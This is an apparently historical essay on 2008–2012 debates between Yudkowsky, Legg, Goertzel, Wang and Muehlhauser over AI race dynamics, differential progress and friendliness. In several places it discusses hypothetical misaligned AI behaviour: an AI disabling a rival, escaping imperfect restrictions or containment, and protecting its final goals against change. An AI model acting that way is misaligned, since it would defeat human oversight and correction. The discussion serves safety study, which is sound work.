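There is also some evidence that people race for reasons other than a failure to feel the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players in a simplified technology race chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's earlier choices and to who was ahead, and players who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Their attitudes to risk alone did not explain these choices. A game is very different from a company laboratory, but if the result carries over, a builder who felt the danger as keenly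 as Yudkowsky did might still cut corners once a rival pulled ahead.

Yudkowsky's better answer depends on how small the target is, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a builder who launches now has a probability *p* of a good outcome. If he finishes his safety research first, the probability rises to *P*, but there is a probability *w* that a rival launches before him, and the rival's AI would turn out well with probability *q*. Waiting therefore gives a probability of (1 − *w*)*P* + *wq*, and he should launch now only if *p* is greater.

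Suppose *P* is 50 per cent and *q* is zero. If *p* is 10 per cent, the builder should launch once a rival is more than 80 per cent likely to beat him. If *p* is 1 per cent, the threshold rises to 98 per cent. If *p* is zero, he should wait even if a rival is nearly certain to beat him, because hurrying gains him nothing. Yudkowsky thought *p* was practically zero for everyone without a finished theory, himself included, so he could tell builders to ignore their rivals.

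A commenter called Yvain did not think *p* was zero. He argued that an AI built on Yudkowsky's unfinished theory would already be more likely to turn out well than one built by someone who had never considered the matter, so Yudkowsky should keep researching only until the last moment at which he could still win. Since Yudkowsky showed no sign of hurrying, Yvain supposed that he must have great contempt for his competitors.

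Yudkowsky's reply, in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, more or less confirmed it. He judged other builders against his younger self. He thought that in 2000 he had been about as able and well informed as anyone could be while still charging ahead without a theory of safety, and that in 2002 he had been about as able as anyone could be while still trying to build a friendly AI on a vague one. That phase did not last. He changed his mind less than four months after finishing his chapter for Goertzel's book. He expected abler people to see the problem for themselves and stop, and he thought those who kept building for years, even when he pushed them, were not good enough to beat him. He believed there was "an upper bound on how smart you can be" while making this mistake, and he called that the last thread on which humanity's fate hung.

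On this theory, arguing with a builder is never worthwhile, because the able ones will change their minds on their own and the others do not matter individually. Yudkowsky admitted that he was generalising from a single case. William Quixote, a reader who replied to him, pointed out two ways the theory could fail. Able people may be willing to take large risks with other people's lives, as he thought oil executives were. People who see the danger may also work for an institution that presses them to continue. Hibbard had made much the same point about wealthy owners in 2003.

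### Shane Legg's objection

Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", thought Yudkowsky's strategy was risky. He summarised it as solving Friendliness first and building a powerful AGI only afterwards. He commented that someone who works on Friendliness without a concrete AGI design will probably miss important things. He also expected solving Friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so he thought a group that insisted on solving it first was unlikely to win.

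Yudkowsky answered that the problems of AGI and Friendly AI could not be separated. He saw Friendly AI as AGI with large parts of the design space crossed out as unstable, so anyone working on it was already working on AGI. Friendliness could not be added to a finished machine: "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." He had already worked out a handful of basic problems that looked to him like automatic killers, and other builders wanted to go ahead without understanding even those. He thought the difficulty of the problem did not depend on how much time was available, and he asked Legg who he was trying to negotiate with.

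Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, sided with Yudkowsky, though he partly conceded Legg's first point. He agreed that thinking about the technical side of an AGI could teach a person something useful about Friendliness, as studying statistics or neuroscience could. But he called it dangerous and wanted people to do it only to learn, never to actually try to build an AGI.

Legg replied that all this left the Institute as one small group among many, trying to solve a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods, so its work was unlikely to affect the future. Most of the AI researchers he talked to thought worrying about AGI safety was nuts, even those who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades. One of these people might well build the first machine. He preferred a machine that would "only probably kill us" to one whose makers had never considered safety,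 which would almost certainly do so. He summed up his policy as maximising the safety of the first powerful AGI, since that was likely to be the one that mattered.

If rivals will win the race 98 times in 100, raising the chance of a good outcome when they win by two percentage points helps as much as raising the chance of a good outcome when the Institute wins from zero to 98 per cent. Someone who thinks like Legg should therefore spend most of his effort on other people's projects.

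Nesov denied that anyone could raise a rival's chance by two points. He compared the problem to guessing a 150-bit secret key. Someone who knows the first 100 bits and finds ten more is no closer to opening the lock, because he needs all of the remaining 50. Nesov argued that late improvements to an unsafe design would likewise leave it just as deadly. Legg answered that if somebody else launched the first AGI, commitment to Friendly AI theory would not save anyone either. He asked for a concrete case in which Nesov would not want to make the first powerful AGI safer. Nesov replied only that it could not become safer without a full solution.

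Neither man could test this. Safety engineering for aircraft or medicines is not usually like a secret key, since partial precautions prevent some accidents. Nesov thought AI was different because human morality, which determines whether the outcome is good, is so complex. If the makers missed part of it, they would have to restrict the AI, and he expected it to escape any restrictions that were even slightly imperfect and destroy everything. Someone who expected a slower takeoff, with time to notice and correct mistakes, could agree with him about morality and still side with Legg.

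Nesov also conceded that if you could convince the leading project of the danger, and its leaders let your team work on Friendliness, you would have turned it into a Friendly AI project and taken it out of the race. Goertzel hoped for something similar. He commented that if a practical project such as his own made the breakthrough, people like Yudkowsky would be well placed to advise on what to do next. Both outcomes would require the safety researchers to be on speaking terms with the builder.

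### Three kinds of strategy

Yudkowsky's chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", is older than the two posts, with a draft dating from August 2006 (Yudkowsky, 2006). The chapter sorts ways of reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate, and it places the question of how to treat builders within that wider scheme.

A unanimous strategy fails if one person or a small group refuses to take part. For AI, it would require every builder in the world to stop, or to follow the same rules, forever. Yudkowsky considers such strategies unworkable and notes that people keep proposing them. Relinquishment usually requires a unanimous strategy. He also thinks that capping some AIs at a safe level of ability is useless unless the capped AIs can stop other people from building uncapped ones. He compares this to dealing cards from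 a deck, where the ace of clubs turns up sooner or later.

A majoritarian strategy needs most people in a large group to act together, such as most of a country's voters. The typical AI builder would have to take safety seriously and learn from others who have managed it. Legislation can help, for example by making researchers publish their plans for keeping an AI friendly, or by penalising those whose AIs do damage. This would not prevent every mistake, so it is enough only if the first powerful AI cannot cause a catastrophe by itself and a majority of friendly AIs can protect people from a few hostile ones. Yudkowsky also thinks that building such a movement takes decades, and that nobody should start one unless they are willing to devote their whole life to it.

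A local strategy needs only enough talent, will and money in one place. Yudkowsky writes that raising $100 million is hard but vastly easier than bringing about a global political change. The local strategy for AI is for one team to build a friendly AI before anyone else builds a powerful one. This requires nothing from the other builders, so a group that adopts it has no particular reason to argue with them.

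Yudkowsky thought the nature of AI, not people's preferences, would determine which strategy could work. The answer depended on whether there would be a "first-mover effect", in which the first AI past some threshold decides the outcome for everyone. A small lead might be enough. In one of his examples, an AI learns to predict how proteins fold three days before its nearest competitor, develops nanotechnology six hours before it, and uses those six hours to disable the competitor. He expected sharp jumps of this kind, so he chose the local strategy. If they did not happen, he wrote, people could still switch to making most AIs friendly, and the technical work done for the harder case would leave them better off.

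The technical work might transfer, but nobody would have done the political work. Yudkowsky himself says a majoritarian strategy takes decades, so a community that waits to see how fast AI develops before talking to the public and the builders will start too late. The local strategy also depends on other people more than it seems to, because the chosen team must finish before anyone else builds an AI "to a lower standard" and has no way to slow its rivals down.

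By this time Yudkowsky was less opposed to regulation. In 2000 he had wanted his supporters to fight or evade any government control of AI. In the chapter, he said he would not campaign for limits on the use of supercomputers in AI research, because he doubted the limits would do much good and expected the whole AI community to resist them. But he would not put significant effort into opposing them either, since he did not expect the makers of a friendly AI to need supercomputers.

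### The builders to come

Yudkowsky was right about the builders he had met. No project of that period produced a general intelligence within the five years that some builders promised, and a few more hours of arguing with the creationist would have changed nothing. But he drew a conclusion about builders in general, and the people at AGI conferences were a poor sample of those who would matter later.

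Yudkowsky thought that able researchers avoided AGI because it looked hopeless, and that they would come back if that changed. He warned in *Above-Average AI Scientists* that a breakthrough might refill the field with "Norvig-class minds", and that the present researchers' poor understanding of Friendly AI would then be no guide to how well the new ones would understand it. Such people did arrive in the 2010s. In 2008 he described this possibility as part of the strategic situation but did not propose preparing for it, for example by getting to know the leading mainstream researchers while few people were competing for their attention.

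There was a sign that builders might have listened. In the chapter, Yudkowsky complains that AI researchers did not see Friendly AI as part of their problem at all, but he admits one exception in a footnote. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a widely used textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, had a section on the risks of AI that mentioned an intelligence explosion and called for research soon. Norvig was also the person Yudkowsky used as his measure of ability.

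The idea that individual builders were harmless could also hold only for a limited time, since Yudkowsky himself had argued in 2001 that better computers would let less able people build dangerous AI. The number of builders would also grow. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites Baum's 2020 survey for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

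Legg was already active in the comments. He took the danger seriously, wanted the first powerful AGI to be as safe as possible, and did not think waiting for a complete theory was an option. Yudkowsky's upper bound implied that such a person would either stop or prove too weak to matter, but Legg went on to co-found DeepMind.

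## Partnership and break with Ben Goertzel, 2007 to 2010

Ben Goertzel kept building AI throughout these arguments, and in January 2008 the Singularity Institute began paying for some of the work, even though Yudkowsky had written in 2005 that everyone would die if Goertzel's company, Novamente, ever reached its goal. Tyler Emerson, who was still the Institute's executive director when the funding began, had announced in 2004 that the Institute would not start building its own AI until it had a theory of friendliness.

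### The Institute as a sponsor

The project was OpenCog, an open-source framework for AGI. According to OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project*, the Institute funded a full-time systems engineer, Gustavo Gama, and a part-time AI developer, Joel Pitt, who co-wrote a 2012 paper with Goertzel on making open-source AGI friendlier. The Institute paid to have code extracted from Novamente's private software and turned into a first version of OpenCog that anyone could use. Novamente contributed staff, and Google paid eleven students to write software for the project that summer.

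Goertzel wanted OpenCog to become the mind of an "AGI toddler", a robot or a character in a virtual world that people could teach. He imagined telling it to build something surprising out of blocks, which would require it to understand the words, handle the blocks and have some idea of what would surprise the speaker. Researchers would study the toddler and then develop it into either something like a human adult or a hybrid with narrow AI programs that were far better than people at particular tasks. By 2010 OpenCog could turn English sentences into logical relationships and control a virtual dog that learned by imitation and reward.

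Goertzel also became the Institute's Director of Research. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) recalled that OpenCog was the only research he directed there. Other people ran the rest, he wrote, and occasional talk of working more closely together came to nothing. The appointment may have been aimed at outsiders. Someone at the Institute later complained on LessWrong that critics had wanted it to write code and have people with academic credentials, but that little changed after it gave them OpenCog and Professor Goertzel.

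After Emerson handed the leadership to Michael Vassar, the Institute decided that OpenCog was outside its focus and stopped funding it, and work on the project slowed in 2009. Goertzel eventually gave up his title because he had no research left to direct. He attributed the loss of funding to the change in management, and he stayed on good terms with Vassar, who sat on the board of Humanity+, a transhumanist organisation that Goertzel chaired. But the partnership seems to have been Emerson's idea from the start. An insider later called Goertzel a long-time opponent of the Institute's ideas and was willing to dismiss the appointment as Emerson's mistake. In October 2010 a reader of Goertzel's post on LessWrong noticed that one page of the Institute's website still called him Director of Research, and that two of the Institute's advertised research areas came from his project.

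### The appeal for funds

Goertzel was by then looking for money elsewhere. In a blog post that October, he announced that he had finished the last chapter of a 900-page book on his design, and estimated that he and his colleagues had built about 40 per cent of the design. To build the rest, he wanted 33 people at an average of $130,000 a year, plus hardware and an office, for about $5 million a year. He bet that this would produce the toddler within five years, for $25 million in all, or as little as $10 million outside the United States.

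Goertzel knew people with that kind of money, and many of them respected the project, but they wanted more confidence that it would work. If they asked an AI expert at their local university, they would probably hear that human-level AI was centuries away. Goertzel thought he needed a demonstration that would do for AGI what Sputnik had done for space flight, and he could not see how to build one without the money.

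Some readers were glad Goertzel was short of it. An anonymous commenter wrote that the Friendly AI problem was still unsolved and that further work on OpenCog would only bring the end of the world closer. Another commenter in the same thread made a longer and more careful case against him. He allowed that people might learn something by building such systems, provided they never ran them. He apologised for hoping that Goertzel would fail in his life's work, but thought the survival of humanity mattered more.

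The comparison with the Holocaust came from a commenter called nick012000. The commenter argued that if Goertzel was 99.9 per cent sure his AI would be safe, the remaining one-in-a-thousand chance of killing six billion people was equivalent, on average, to killing six million, so going ahead was morally equivalent to committing the Holocaust. Another reader answered that about 50 million people die every year, so by the same arithmetic an AI that could prevent half of those deaths would be well worth the risk.

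Goertzel replied that people influenced by the Institute always began by claiming that an AGI without a guarantee of friendliness was almost certain to kill everyone. When he asked for the argument, they fell back on saying that he could not be sure it wouldn't. He agreed that he could not be sure, but said the same was true of many other technologies, and that a good AGI might protect people from some of them. The arithmetic in the comment counts the risk of building AGI but not the risk of not building it, so the same reasoning would rule out almost any powerful technology.

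Some of the exchange was civil. One reader wrote that he had previously heard only the Institute's side and was now thinking about it more critically. Another urged Goertzel to debate the Institute, arguing that one side was wasting its efforts. Goertzel said he and the Institute had already debated for years, by email and in person. He said he had asked Yudkowsky, Vassar and Anna Salamon, another member of the Institute, for the detailed argument but had never received it.

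### The "Scary Idea"

About two weeks of emails prompted Goertzel to write a fuller reply, which he posted on 29 October. He gave the name "Scary Idea" to the claim that moving towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, but rejected the "very probably". He still could not find the argument written out in one place, so he reconstructed it from four claims he had often heard from people around the Institute.

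One claim was that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people. Goertzel found this plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring some sense of connection to other beings. He had already told his commenters that he thought the claim was beside the point, because he and his colleagues would be designing a mind, not picking one at random, and would be trying to make it good by human standards.

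People at the Institute also held that human values are fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might soon lose all respect for them. Goertzel thought human values were robust because they had changed many times and already took many forms, and he expected them to keep changing alongside AGI. He compared them to a living system that replaces a lost part with something similar but not identical.

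He partly conceded the point on hard takeoff, as he had in 2002. He thought one was possible but could not estimate the odds. He considered it very unlikely, though, until an AGI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual.

The last claim was that a hard takeoff would probably end badly unless it started from a provably friendly design. Goertzel said he had no strong sense of how likely a bad outcome was. He thought that would depend on features of the AGI that researchers could identify only by experimenting with early systems.

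He also doubted that anyone could provide the proof. A mathematical proof applies to the real world only under assumptions, including assumptions about physics, which scientists sometimes revise. Human values are vague and shifting, and people mostly know them through experience and empathy, so nobody knew how to write them down as a precise goal. He suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing power would be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that he thought might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

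The proof Yudkowsky wanted in 2008 was a guarantee about the program and did not cover surprises in physics, so he was asking for less than Goertzel supposed. The objection about values is much stronger, because even a perfect proof that an AI will pursue a goal doesn't help if its makers specified the wrong goal. Yudkowsky agreed, and this was one of his main reasons for not building an AI yet.

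Goertzel proposed to build early systems such as artificial toddlers, helpers for scientists and robot maids, and to study their ethics as well as their intelligence. Researchers would develop a theory from the results, and humanity would then decide what to do next. It might build a superhuman AI, pause because of the risks, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard people against dangerous technology. His main worry about this plan was that "nasty people" would take the early systems and misuse them or rush ahead.

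Goertzel's own argument weakens this plan. He wrote in the same post that humanity would not voluntarily halt technological progress, and gave that as a reason to press on. If he was right, a pause would not really be an option after his experiments. His worry about misuse also fits badly with open-source code, which the nasty people could download. When a reader raised this earlier that month, he answered that people skilled in technology seldom want mass destruction, and that the "good guys" had a chance to get there first.

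### The replies on LessWrong

Readers on LessWrong took the post seriously, and several thought it basically reasonable. In one of the best replies, about the fragility of values, the commenter thought the main danger was that building roughly human values into a machine is very hard, and that most AGI programmers seemed to underestimate the difficulty and settle for crude substitutes. The commenter was less worried that the values would drift once built in. Goertzel's description of values as vague, shifting and mostly unspoken supports this point, although he had offered it as an objection to the Institute.

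Others thought Goertzel had misunderstood "provable". On their reading, the AI would have to prove to itself that a change to its own code would preserve its values, while its designers would need only a thorough understanding of morality. That is a weaker requirement than the one Goertzel attacked, but it is also weaker than the one Yudkowsky set out in 2008.

Another commenter objected to Goertzel's remark that showing something scary is possible is very different from showing it is likely. In the commenter's example, continuing AI development is worth 1 if it goes well and minus 1,000,000 if it destroys humanity, while stopping to work on safety is worth 0. With a 1 per cent chance of destruction, continuing has an expected value of about minus 10,000. The commenter argued that even someone who gives that 1 per cent estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being right, and otherwise sees no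 danger, should value continuing at about minus 99 and so should stop.

Critics called this Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of infinite reward outweighs everything else. A defender replied that 1 per cent chances are not tiny and come up quite often. The better objection was that, by the race argument, stopping also risks the million-point loss, so it is not worth 0. A reader who made this point noted that nobody had a good estimate of how much caution would improve safety or how much time it would lose.

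The argument about testing concerned a central part of Goertzel's plan. Programmers expect new software to fail at first, so they run it, see what goes wrong and fix it. Several commenters said that this method doesn't work if the program might improve itself out of control during the test. Others replied that refusing to test would be even more reckless, and that a team able to build an intelligent machine should be able to build something to contain it during tests.

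One reader suggested a middle course in which the AI would propose improvements to its own code to the researchers but never run them itself. Researchers could meanwhile use several such AIs, kept isolated and somewhat more intelligent than people, to help find a proof of friendliness, which humans would then check. He thought a project like this, with a year's lead over a reckless one, would be safer than a project that refused to build any AGI before it had a proof, because the second was likely to lose the race. His plan depends on his confidence that runaway self-improvement cannot begin until an AI is well beyond human ability. Someone who thought it could begin earlier would consider the isolated AIs themselves dangerous.

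Readers also argued over whether Goertzel's fear of nasty people was separate from the Scary Idea. One had always counted it as part of the Scary Idea, since at least one idiot would go ahead when everyone else drew back. Another explained the difference using nuclear weapons: controlling who gets bombs can address the fear that someone will use one, but if any nuclear reaction would set fire to the atmosphere, nobody must ever start one. Goertzel's plan makes sense against the first danger but not the second.

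Much of the thread was about Goertzel's complaint that he could find no clear statement of the argument. Some readers found this odd, because the four claims he had put together matched what they had been reading on LessWrong. But when others asked for a single link, the best anyone could offer was Yudkowsky's chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* and a post that, according to its title, gave his conclusions without his reasons. One reader went through the chapter and could not find the argument. Another, who donated to the Institute, asked for its premises, probability estimates and outside references, and said the present evidence did not justify "making holocaust comparisons on the blogs of AI researchers". Goertzel was right to complain, because people had told him to give up his life's work on the basis of an argument that nobody had set out properly.

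### Was Nick Bostrom a doubter?

Goertzel wrote that most knowledgeable futurists who had encountered the Scary Idea did not accept it, and he named Robin Hanson, Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil as examples. He had good evidence for including Hanson, who had said publicly that he had read all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with the conclusion about values.

When a LessWrong reader asked for a reference on the views of Bostrom, the philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, someone cited his essay *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which warns about AI that is not friendly. A third reader replied that Goertzel urged caution too, and that the question was whether Bostrom thought projects like Goertzel's would probably end the human race if nobody worked out a theory of friendliness first. The person who had cited the essay agreed that it did not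 settle this, and nobody found a text that did.

So Goertzel could fairly have said that Bostrom had not endorsed the Scary Idea, but he had no evidence that Bostrom rejected it. He seems to have judged by tone, since he had told his blog's readers that Bostrom's writing was wiser and much less given to "grandiose statements". His claim looked weaker after 2014, when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made a long and careful case for much the same worry.

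Expert opinion on this was easy to misread. In the discussion, one reader contrasted Yudkowsky's 2005 remark about Novamente with a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, who had put the risk from machine intelligence at 5 per cent. Another pointed out that these were different probabilities. The 5 per cent was the chance that someone builds such an AI and it turns out badly, while Yudkowsky was talking about the chance that it turns out badly if Novamente builds it first. If the participants thought there was a one in ten chance that anybody would build the machine, their 5 per cent would mean even odds of disaster once somebody had.

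### Partners who disagree about takeoff

Goertzel and Yudkowsky had been arguing about takeoff since 2000, and their shared project changed neither man's mind. Because they disagreed about takeoff speed, they also disagreed about what kind of research the Institute had funded, and making the toddler-level AI better behaved would not have settled this. If a takeoff cannot begin until a machine plainly matches a very intelligent person, a toddler-level AI is a safe experiment and a good way to learn about machine ethics, so the Institute had funded something close to safety research. If a takeoff can begin earlier or without visible warning, the Institute had funded the most dangerous kind of capabilities research.

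Goertzel and the Institute might still have agreed on where to stop. Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was very unlikely below a certain threshold. A partner who feared that one could come earlier could have asked him to accept a lower threshold and promise an outside review before crossing it. He mentions no such condition in his account of the partnership. Yudkowsky had recommended similar low-effort precautions in 2001, such as his improvement counter, but by 2003 he had lost faith in them. The Institute therefore had little to ask of Goertzel in return for its funding.

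The Institute also could not take back the work it had funded, because the code was open source. After 2009 it had less influence over OpenCog than before, while any risk from the project had not decreased.

The friendship survived. Goertzel remained an adviser to the Institute and praised its Singularity Summits, a series of public conferences, for inviting speakers who disagreed with it. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), published two years later, begins with a list of things the two men agreed on. The Institute gained little more from the partnership than the ability to argue with Goertzel on friendly terms.

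Losing the Institute's support slowed OpenCog but did not end it. By October 2010 Goertzel had nearly secured funding for a handful of people to work on it full-time for two years. LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people and organisations, lists later backers including the Hong Kong Polytechnic University (through government grants), the Jeffrey Epstein Foundation, the robot maker Hanson Robotics, and SingularityNET, a company that Goertzel later founded. With their help OpenCog continued for many years, but it never produced an AI with the abilities of a toddler.

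## Slowing capabilities and speeding safety, and what AGI researchers answered in 2012

In January 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's new director, began a series of written debates with AGI researchers, starting with Goertzel. "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", a paper he wrote with his Institute colleague Anna Salamon, recommended speeding up safety research and slowing down capabilities research, so that the first superhuman AGI would be safe. A preprint was online by 31 March, according to Muehlhauser's *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*, and a week later he raised the policy with Pei Wang.

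### Changing the order of inventions

The policy applied to AI an idea from Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks*, published ten years earlier (Bostrom, 2002). Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology that would make a lot of money. An imperfect ban is good enough for some dangers, such as chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single release of nanobots that can copy themselves in the wild could kill everyone, so a ban on those would have to be perfect. He thought people could influence how fast technologies developed, and perhaps in what order. He proposed delaying the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while holding back biological weapons. If a development helped attack and defence equally, he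 considered it neutral for security unless a responsible country made it.

Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, suggests the Mohists of ancient China as a very early forerunner. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states and taught threatened cities how to defend themselves.

Bostrom did not want to slow AI down. He listed superintelligence among the technologies to develop early, because it could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive nanobots and a defence against them. He argued that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence sooner or later, and that developing nanotechnology first would do little to reduce them. Yudkowsky had also argued, in 2000, for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology.

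Muehlhauser and Salamon instead divided AI research itself, separating work on capabilities from work on safety. The Alignment Forum's reference page on *differential intellectual progress* gives their general principle as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress." According to the page, a friendly AI requires both a way to build AGI and a theory of friendliness, whereas an unfriendly one requires only the first, so progress on capabilities alone brings an unfriendly AI closer. Muehlhauser told Wang that almost all the resources aimed at AGI were going to capabilities.

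To illustrate the policy with invented numbers, suppose that at the present pace safety research needs another 40 years and AGI will arrive in 30, with three quarters of the safety work done. Slowing capabilities research by a quarter would delay AGI until the safety work was finished, 40 years from now. Speeding up safety research by a third would instead finish it in 30 years, in time for AGI. Smaller changes to both would also work. With safety research a sixth faster and capabilities research an eighth slower, both would finish in a little over 34 years.

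Speeding up both capabilities and safety research by a third does not help. AGI arrives in 22.5 years and the safety theory in 30. The gap shrinks from ten years to 7.5, but a quarter of the safety work is still undone when AGI arrives, as before. A donor who pays for AI research in general, hoping some of the money will reach safety, may therefore achieve nothing for safety.

Yudkowsky thought economic growth made things worse. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (Yudkowsky, 2013), where FAI means Friendly AI, he argued that safety theory depends on long chains of insight in which each step must wait for the one before. Builders could more easily assemble an unsafe AI from many pieces, so extra people and computers would help them more. If a boom sped up capabilities work by a third but safety work by only a sixth, AGI would arrive in 22.5 years with about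 a third of the safety work undone. He preferred a deadline of 2055 to one of 2035, but he did not think trying to slow the economy was a good use of anyone's effort.

Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, appears to reject the premise that safety research is harder to parallelize than AI research, in an interview cited in an answer to *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?* (2020). Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a newer reason to worry that safety will fall behind, which is that AI that does AI research would probably speed up capabilities more than it speeds up safety research.

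For the Institute, slowing capabilities research and speeding safety research was a middle course between recruiting the builders and opposing them. A ban fails if one builder ignores it, but a slowdown can partly work, because each researcher who changes topic may gain a little time. The race argument is weaker against a slowdown, although it still applies if the people who slow down are the careful ones. The Institute also judged the work rather than the person, so it could tell a builder that his knowledge was valuable and invite him to use it on safety. But while he can applaud faster safety research without sacrificing anything, slower capabilities research means giving up some of the work he cares about most.

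### Wang's adaptive machines

Wang, the Temple University researcher who developed the reasoning system NARS, was by then also chief editor of the field's journal. *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012) opens with statements that Muehlhauser and Goertzel had already agreed on. Wang accepted them too, depending on what "AGI" meant. They included the claims that AGI was likely this century, that it might threaten humanity's existence and that a good outcome would take careful effort. Muehlhauser thought his policy followed naturally from these statements. But they also included the claim that humanity was unlikely to halt technological progress voluntarily, which counted against the policy.

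Wang called the recommendation wrong, mainly because it rested on a speculative idea of what AGI would be. Muehlhauser and Salamon defined intelligence as the capacity to use resources efficiently to bring about whatever an agent prefers, while Wang defined it as the ability to adapt when knowledge and resources are insufficient. He said most AGI researchers did not share Muehlhauser and Salamon's definition, and that AGI of that kind "will never be built".

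Muehlhauser replied that his definition was the broader one and included Wang's machines. Wang did not think breadth was an advantage, because it grouped NARS with AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect reasoner that would need unlimited computing power. He did not consider AIXI intelligent, because it never has to cope with limits. He thought most of Muehlhauser's conclusions concerned machines like AIXI and had little to do with NARS or most existing projects.

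Muehlhauser's argument, though, required a machine with lasting goals, not infinite computing power, since gathering resources and staying in operation help with almost any goal. Wang denied that an intelligent machine would have lasting goals. In an adaptive system, he wrote, experience keeps producing new goals that need not follow logically from the designer's, and only someone who controlled all of the machine's experience could control its goals. He concluded that a friendly AI would come mainly from "proper education, not proper design", and added that nobody can require parents to give birth only to a "safe baby" who will never become a criminal.

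Muehlhauser agreed that a machine would change its intermediate goals as it learned, but he expected an advanced one to protect its final goals, because it would be less likely to achieve them if it stopped pursuing them. If a superintelligent machine's only final goal were to finish *Super Mario Bros.* within 30 minutes, people could not predict its every move but could be fairly sure that it would finish the game. He thought the hard part was telling such a machine to do what people want.

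Neither man had a machine to test this on, but Wang's view is not very reassuring even if it is correct. One reader of the dialogue objected that people are terrible at educating children, and that a machine would lack the drives and physical limits that make most adults predictable. This reader thought Wang had argued strongly against funding safety research but had given no reason not to cut funding for capabilities. Another reader thought the comparison with children favoured Wang, because teachers of an AI could watch its thoughts, copy the AIs that turned out well and raise them all in a controlled virtual world. Somebody else pointed out that most children grow up to be average people, not tyrants, and was asked in reply how dangerous an average person would be with greatly superhuman power.

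Wang also said that Yudkowsky's approach had serious conceptual problems, and that AGI researchers had ignored it only because nobody had bothered to criticise it. Muehlhauser largely agreed. He wrote that Friendly AI might be incoherent and looked impossible at the moment, but that hard problems often look that way until somebody has a few key insights. He supported the research because it might be the only way to a good future. This honest answer weakened his request, because slowing capabilities makes sense if safety research needs 40 or even 80 years, but only postpones the problem if that research can never succeed.

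### Bird flu and the burden of proof

Wang thought research would reveal which kind of AGI was possible, and that banning research because of imaginary risks would do as much harm as risky research. Muehlhauser had asked for a slowdown, not a ban. Wang concluded that greater safety could come only from "more research on all related topics".

Muehlhauser asked Wang whether he believed that more research always means more safety, whatever the subject. He gave the example of Ron Fouchier, a virologist who had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus in a way that made it more dangerous to people, and asked whether scientists should now try hard to make it even deadlier. Muehlhauser added that he was not comparing AGI with a supervirus in general and only wanted to understand Wang's objection.

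Wang answered, without discussing the virus, that nobody currently had "the evidence or argument" to ask others to slow their research for safety's sake. He did not object to people promoting their own line of work and trying to attract others to it.

The comparison defeats the general rule, because hardly anyone believes that all research makes people safer, but it does not show that AGI research belongs in the same class as making a virus deadlier. A virologist can say what the pathogen is and how it kills, whereas Wang denied that the kind of AGI Muehlhauser feared could exist. Their underlying disagreement was about the burden of proof. Yudkowsky's 2008 rule placed it on builders, who had to know that going ahead was safe, while Wang placed it on critics, who had to show that it was not. But Wang also believed that the knowledge needed to judge would come from building AGI, so the critics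 could not have had their evidence until the builders were well advanced. Waiting for that evidence is acceptable if there is still time to act on it, which again depends on the speed of takeoff.

Goertzel also put the burden of proof on those who warned of catastrophe. In the first part of his debate with Muehlhauser, he said he "would stop doing the work" if someone gave him a rational argument that it would most probably destroy humanity, but that he had not yet received one. He wanted the Institute to publish a rigorous case for what his 2010 post had called the "Scary Idea", repudiate the idea, or admit that it was only an intuition.

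Muehlhauser said publicly that the Scary Idea was a common view at the Institute, but that nobody had yet published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He said he would work through the argument and write up whatever he concluded. Goertzel thanked him for a "genuinely rational response". They agreed that a good model would be a recent paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, which argued carefully that a Singularity was plausible. Muehlhauser wished that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written that paper ten years earlier.

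Goertzel's promise was limited, because an argument that his work had a 20 per cent chance of destroying humanity would not have met his condition. The policy also rested on a much weaker claim than the Scary Idea. "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" claimed only that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits. Goertzel called this "almost obvious". Anyone who accepts it has a reason to prefer work that improves control. Goertzel could accept it and keep building because he expected control to come from raising an AGI "in a caring way" and bringing it into society, which required building one first.

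Goertzel also doubted that a machine would keep a pointless goal, such as turning every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse. Bostrom had argued that in principle almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel replied that what matters is which combinations are likely in practice, and that a superintelligence told to calculate the digits of pi would probably drift to a less idiotic goal. A reader answered that many people already devote their lives to pi. Muehlhauser could not see why a machine would abandon a final goal it had every reason to protect. Goertzel thought both sides held strong intuitions but could defend only much weaker claims by reason, and he counted among those intuitions his own belief that OpenCog would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly.

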